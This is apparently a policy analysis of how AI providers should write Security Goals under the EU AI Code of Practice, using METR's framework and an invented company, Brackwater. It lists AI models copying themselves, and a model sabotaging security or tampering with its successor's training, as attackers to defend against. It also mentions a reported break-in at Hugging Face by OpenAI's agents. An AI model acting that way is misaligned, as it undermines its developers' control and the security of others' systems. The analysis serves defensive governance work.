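Other companies should react to incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act. A provider that runs similar agents has reason to check whether its own Security Goal covers hundreds of them acting together.

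### What METR's sample framework specifies

METR's sample framework for an imaginary developer, last revised in November 2025, is the closest thing to a published template. METR marks which passages come from the Code, from California's SB 53 or from neither. METR says it does not consider the sample state-of-the-art or sufficient to make the risks acceptable, and that developers are free to choose other tiers.

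The table shows its tiers for cyberattacks and weapons. The developer must have the listed security before it begins development.

| Tier | How METR measures it | Security required | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, tier 1 | With 50% reliability, the model solves hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | RAND's SL3 goal | "Most malicious attackers" |
| Cyberattacks, tier 2 | The same, for challenges that take 40 hours | RAND's SL4 | Sophisticated state-level attackers; the model itself |
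| Chemical and biological weapons | The model makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with weapons that could kill more than 100 people | RAND's SL3, with independent assurance | "Most malicious attackers" |

The second cyber tier and the independent assurance are new since METR's August version. Both are worth copying, because the extra tier makes clear when the list starts to include state attackers, and the assurance means that the developer isn't the only judge of its own security.

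The descriptions of attackers are less useful. "Most malicious attackers" doesn't specify how many people the attackers have, their budget or their starting access. RAND's SL3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, but a reader still won't know how many insiders acting together the developer plans for. The descriptions include state attackers only once a model is very good at hacking, although a state might want a model for other reasons.

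A provider that copies the weapons tier may find that its model has already reached it. METR notes that the developers of three 2025 models, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, assumed as a precaution that these models might have reached an equivalent tier. A provider with a similar model needs a further tier, and METR suggests one for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

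METR's August version set a tier for AI research, which a model reaches if it can complete, with 50% reliability, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. Before building such a model, the developer had to have at least SL3 security, including protection against insiders and against the model copying itself. A model at this tier helps researchers a lot but doesn't necessarily replace them, so a provider that expects to automate much of its research should probably plan for stronger attackers.

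### An invented example with two models

The company, models and goals in this example are all invented. Brackwater sells Model A, which makes a competent hacker somewhat faster. One downloadable model is just as good at hacking but worse at most other things, so Model A isn't exempt from Commitment 6. Model A has not reached any of Brackwater's higher risk tiers. In ten months, the company will begin pre-training Model B, which it expects to automate much of AI research.

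> **Invented Security Goal for Model A**
>
> We intend our security to stop the following attackers from obtaining Model A's parameters. The first is a team of outsiders without state backing that is as capable as ten experienced professionals with current AI tools and spends nine months and EUR 1 million, not counting pay. The team has major attack infrastructure but no access to our company at the start. The second is any insider, which means any one person with access to our systems, including executives and suppliers' staff, or any AI system we use, in any number of copies. We also intend to prevent accidental leaks. The other attackers we expect are criminal groups that spend up to EUR 3 million and state hackers whose broad campaigns reach us by chance. We exclude outside operations that a state aims specifically at us, because a downloadable model is as good at cyberattacks as Model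 A, Model A has reached none of our higher risk tiers, and our review this month found no sign that states are targeting companies like ours. This exclusion ends three months before we begin pre-training Model B.

The AI Office might object to the exclusion, because Measure 6.1 counts expected capabilities and Brackwater already expects Model B to be much more powerful. Brackwater could answer that Model B has no parameters to steal yet, which is reasonable only because the exclusion has an end date. A spy who gets into the network while the company is protecting only Model A could wait for Model B, so Brackwater should use the last three months to look for intruders as well as finish its new defences.

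> **Invented Security Goal for Model B**
>
> From the start of pre-training, we intend our security to stop every attacker covered by the goal for Model A from obtaining Model B's parameters. We also intend to stop:
>
> - state operations that target us with up to 100 people, one year, EUR 10 million and state resources such as intercepted communications, planted employees and break-ins;
> - any two people with access acting together, even if a state directs both;
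> - companies and criminal groups that spend up to EUR 10 million;
> - copies of Model B that weaken our security or tamper with the training of its successor.
>
> We do not expect top-priority operations by the most capable states while at least two competitors have equally capable models. If that changes, we will stop training until we can show that the risk of theft is acceptable.

| Attacker added for Model B | Why Brackwater adds it |
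|---|---|
| States that target the company | Whoever steals Model B can use it to build better models, which is valuable to a state even if it has no use for Model A |
| Two insiders acting together | A state that learns that sensitive actions need two approvals can recruit a second person |
| Richer companies and gangs | A rival could use Model B to catch up, so it could justify spending more on the theft |
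| Model B, as a saboteur | It will write code and run experiments, so it will have access to the systems that train its successor |

AI companies commonly treat automated research as a separate danger. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose safety policies address risks from autonomous AI improvement. The Code also includes the ability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk.

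The weakest part of the goal for Model B is its reason for leaving out top-priority state operations. Brackwater can't see its competitors' unreleased models, so it may not know when it has taken the lead. A patient state may also want the company's whole series of models. The promise to stop training is more valuable, and it would be stronger if it took effect whenever Brackwater could not confirm that two competitors had caught up.

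### What the AI Office receives, and when

The AI Office sees the goal in the Model Report, along with the provider's account of how its security mitigations meet it. Measure 7.3(3) requires both but does not explicitly require reasons for the choice of attackers, so a provider could describe a goal that excludes states without explaining why. But Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and it is hard to see how a provider could justify the risk of theft without explaining which attackers it expects. The AI Office can also ask for the provider's records of the decision.

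Under Measure 7.3(4), the report must also describe, at a high level, how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ from current ones, and which new security mitigations the provider intends to introduce for them. In the invented example, Model A's report should therefore include some information about Model B. This could matter a lot if Brackwater never sells Model B. A Model Report is due only when a provider places a model on the market, so if in-house use doesn't count as that, Model B may never have its own report.

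A Signatory normally has to provide the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the Signatory is acting in good faith, the report can be up to 15 business days late, as long as the Signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification of the risks but doesn't have to include the Security Goal, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees which attackers its security is meant to stop.

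#### Updates

Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification of the risks. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. The provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, but if it is deliberately changing a model already on the market, it must finish the update before it releases the change. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of the update being confirmed.

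A provider must also write a new report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, its tendencies and what its surroundings let it do) have not changed, or where a more capable model will replace it within a month.

The exception for unchanged models creates a gap, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. The examples in Measure 7.6 don't specifically mention stronger attackers, although the general duty to update covers them if they make the risk unacceptable. Measure 7.2 requires a provider to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and Measure 7.6 makes it a ground for an update if any of them occurs. A provider can therefore close the gap by putting the events that reopen the Security Goal on that list,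 so that a change in attackers leads to a new report.

#### What national security law may remove

Under Measure 7.7, a Signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security laws that apply to it require this. The Code doesn't limit these to European laws, so an American provider might have to remove classified information that a US agency had shared about a foreign hacking group. A Signatory may not redact the AI Office's copy to protect commercial secrets or because an agency has informally asked it to.

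The redactions could remove the evidence a provider uses to decide whether to expect attacks by states. The AI Office can reduce this problem by asking for the conclusion without the source. "We expect routine operations by at least one capable state" is enough to judge which defences the provider needs, and it may not reveal anything secret. The AI Office can also check the provider's risk framework, because Measure 1.4 requires unredacted access to it and makes no exception for national security.

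### Faults a reviewer should look for

The table gives invented wording for common faults and a question that a reviewer could ask about each.

| Fault | Sign | Question for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats the Code's words and describes nobody | "We protect against non-state external threats, insider threats and other expected threat actors" | Who are the other expected actors, and what could the insiders do? |
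| It names a RAND level but no attacker | "Our goal is SL3" | Does this include your own models and accidental leaks? |
| It excludes states without reasons | "Nation-state actors are out of scope" | What evidence did you consider, and when? |
| It is fixed to an old model | It describes a model you have replaced, or ignores one in training | Who would want the model you are training now? |
| It promises too much | "We protect against all threats, including nation-states" | Do you mean routine operations or top-priority ones, and what tests support this? |
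| It gives attackers no resources or starting access | "We defend against sophisticated criminals" | How many people, with how much money and what access? |
| It conflicts with your other documents | Your tests assume that a state will misuse the model, but your goal includes no state | Why would that state not steal the model? |

Repeating the Code's wording is less of a problem for outsiders than for the other classes of attacker, because the Glossary already gives the outsiders' number, time and budget. A goal that only repeats "other expected threat actors" doesn't specify anyone. An informed reader can tell from "SL3" which attackers RAND had in mind, but these don't include every insider in the Code's definition.

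A promise to stop every attacker probably puts the provider in breach of Measure 6.2, which requires it to meet its goal. The promise also hides how strong an attacker the company has actually prepared for, which is what a reviewer most needs to see.

A Security Goal written for an older model is easy to miss because its wording may contain no errors. A reviewer should compare the goal's date with the dates of the latest capability tests and the provider's forecast for the next tier. If the provider now expects to reach that tier a year sooner but hasn't changed the goal, it should be able to explain why.

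Conflicts between documents are harder to spot but can reveal more. For example, Appendix 3.2 requires providers to test a model with methods at least as good as those of the people who might misuse it. The test reports should therefore show how capable the provider thinks these people are. If these people include a well-funded state programme, the provider needs a good explanation for a Security Goal that covers no attacker stronger than a group of ten criminals.

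Reviewers outside the AI Office usually see only a public summary. They can fairly criticise the summary as vague, but the full goal may be more specific.

### What the AI Office has said and done so far

The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on Security Goals, or to have publicly accepted or rejected one. There is also no public sign that the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs to help companies apply the Code consistently, has discussed them.

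The Taskforce met four times from January to July 2026. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* covers the third meeting. CADE also reports that the fourth dealt with monitoring models after release, competition between developers, and copyright. Neither account mentions Security Goals, but both are short summaries, so the subject may still have come up.

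Two of the topics affect how a provider should write its goal. At the third meeting, participants considered combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers into a regularly updated, industry-wide forecast. A provider that forecast a much later date than the industry would then find it harder to delay adding stronger attackers to its goal.

At the fourth meeting, the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern providers that consider advancing their models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. It stressed that providers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This suggests that the AI Office would be sceptical of a provider that left an attacker out of its security goal because its competitors had done so, though in the account of the meeting the point isn't applied to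 security.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, shows what detailed guidance could look like. It interprets Commitment 8 by its wording, context and purpose, and takes account of proportionality. It also compares the requirements with best practice in other safety-critical industries and makes practical recommendations, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. No similar report on Commitment 6 seems to exist, although its phrase "other expected threat actors" needs explaining at least as much as Commitment 8 does.

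Enforcement has started, but little about it is public. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. That article contains the cybersecurity duty, so the AI Office may have asked about their security, but this is not confirmed. The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which could reveal a gap between a company's stated goal and its real defences.

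*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to companies' information is necessary but not enough, because providers also choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The same approach would suit Security Goals. Every provider could use a standard form to state which attackers it excluded, why, and when it last checked.

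The AI Office could introduce such a form through guidance, without waiting for a new Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so a review would be due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. If the text changes, the AI Office will invite Signatories to sign the new version. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time.
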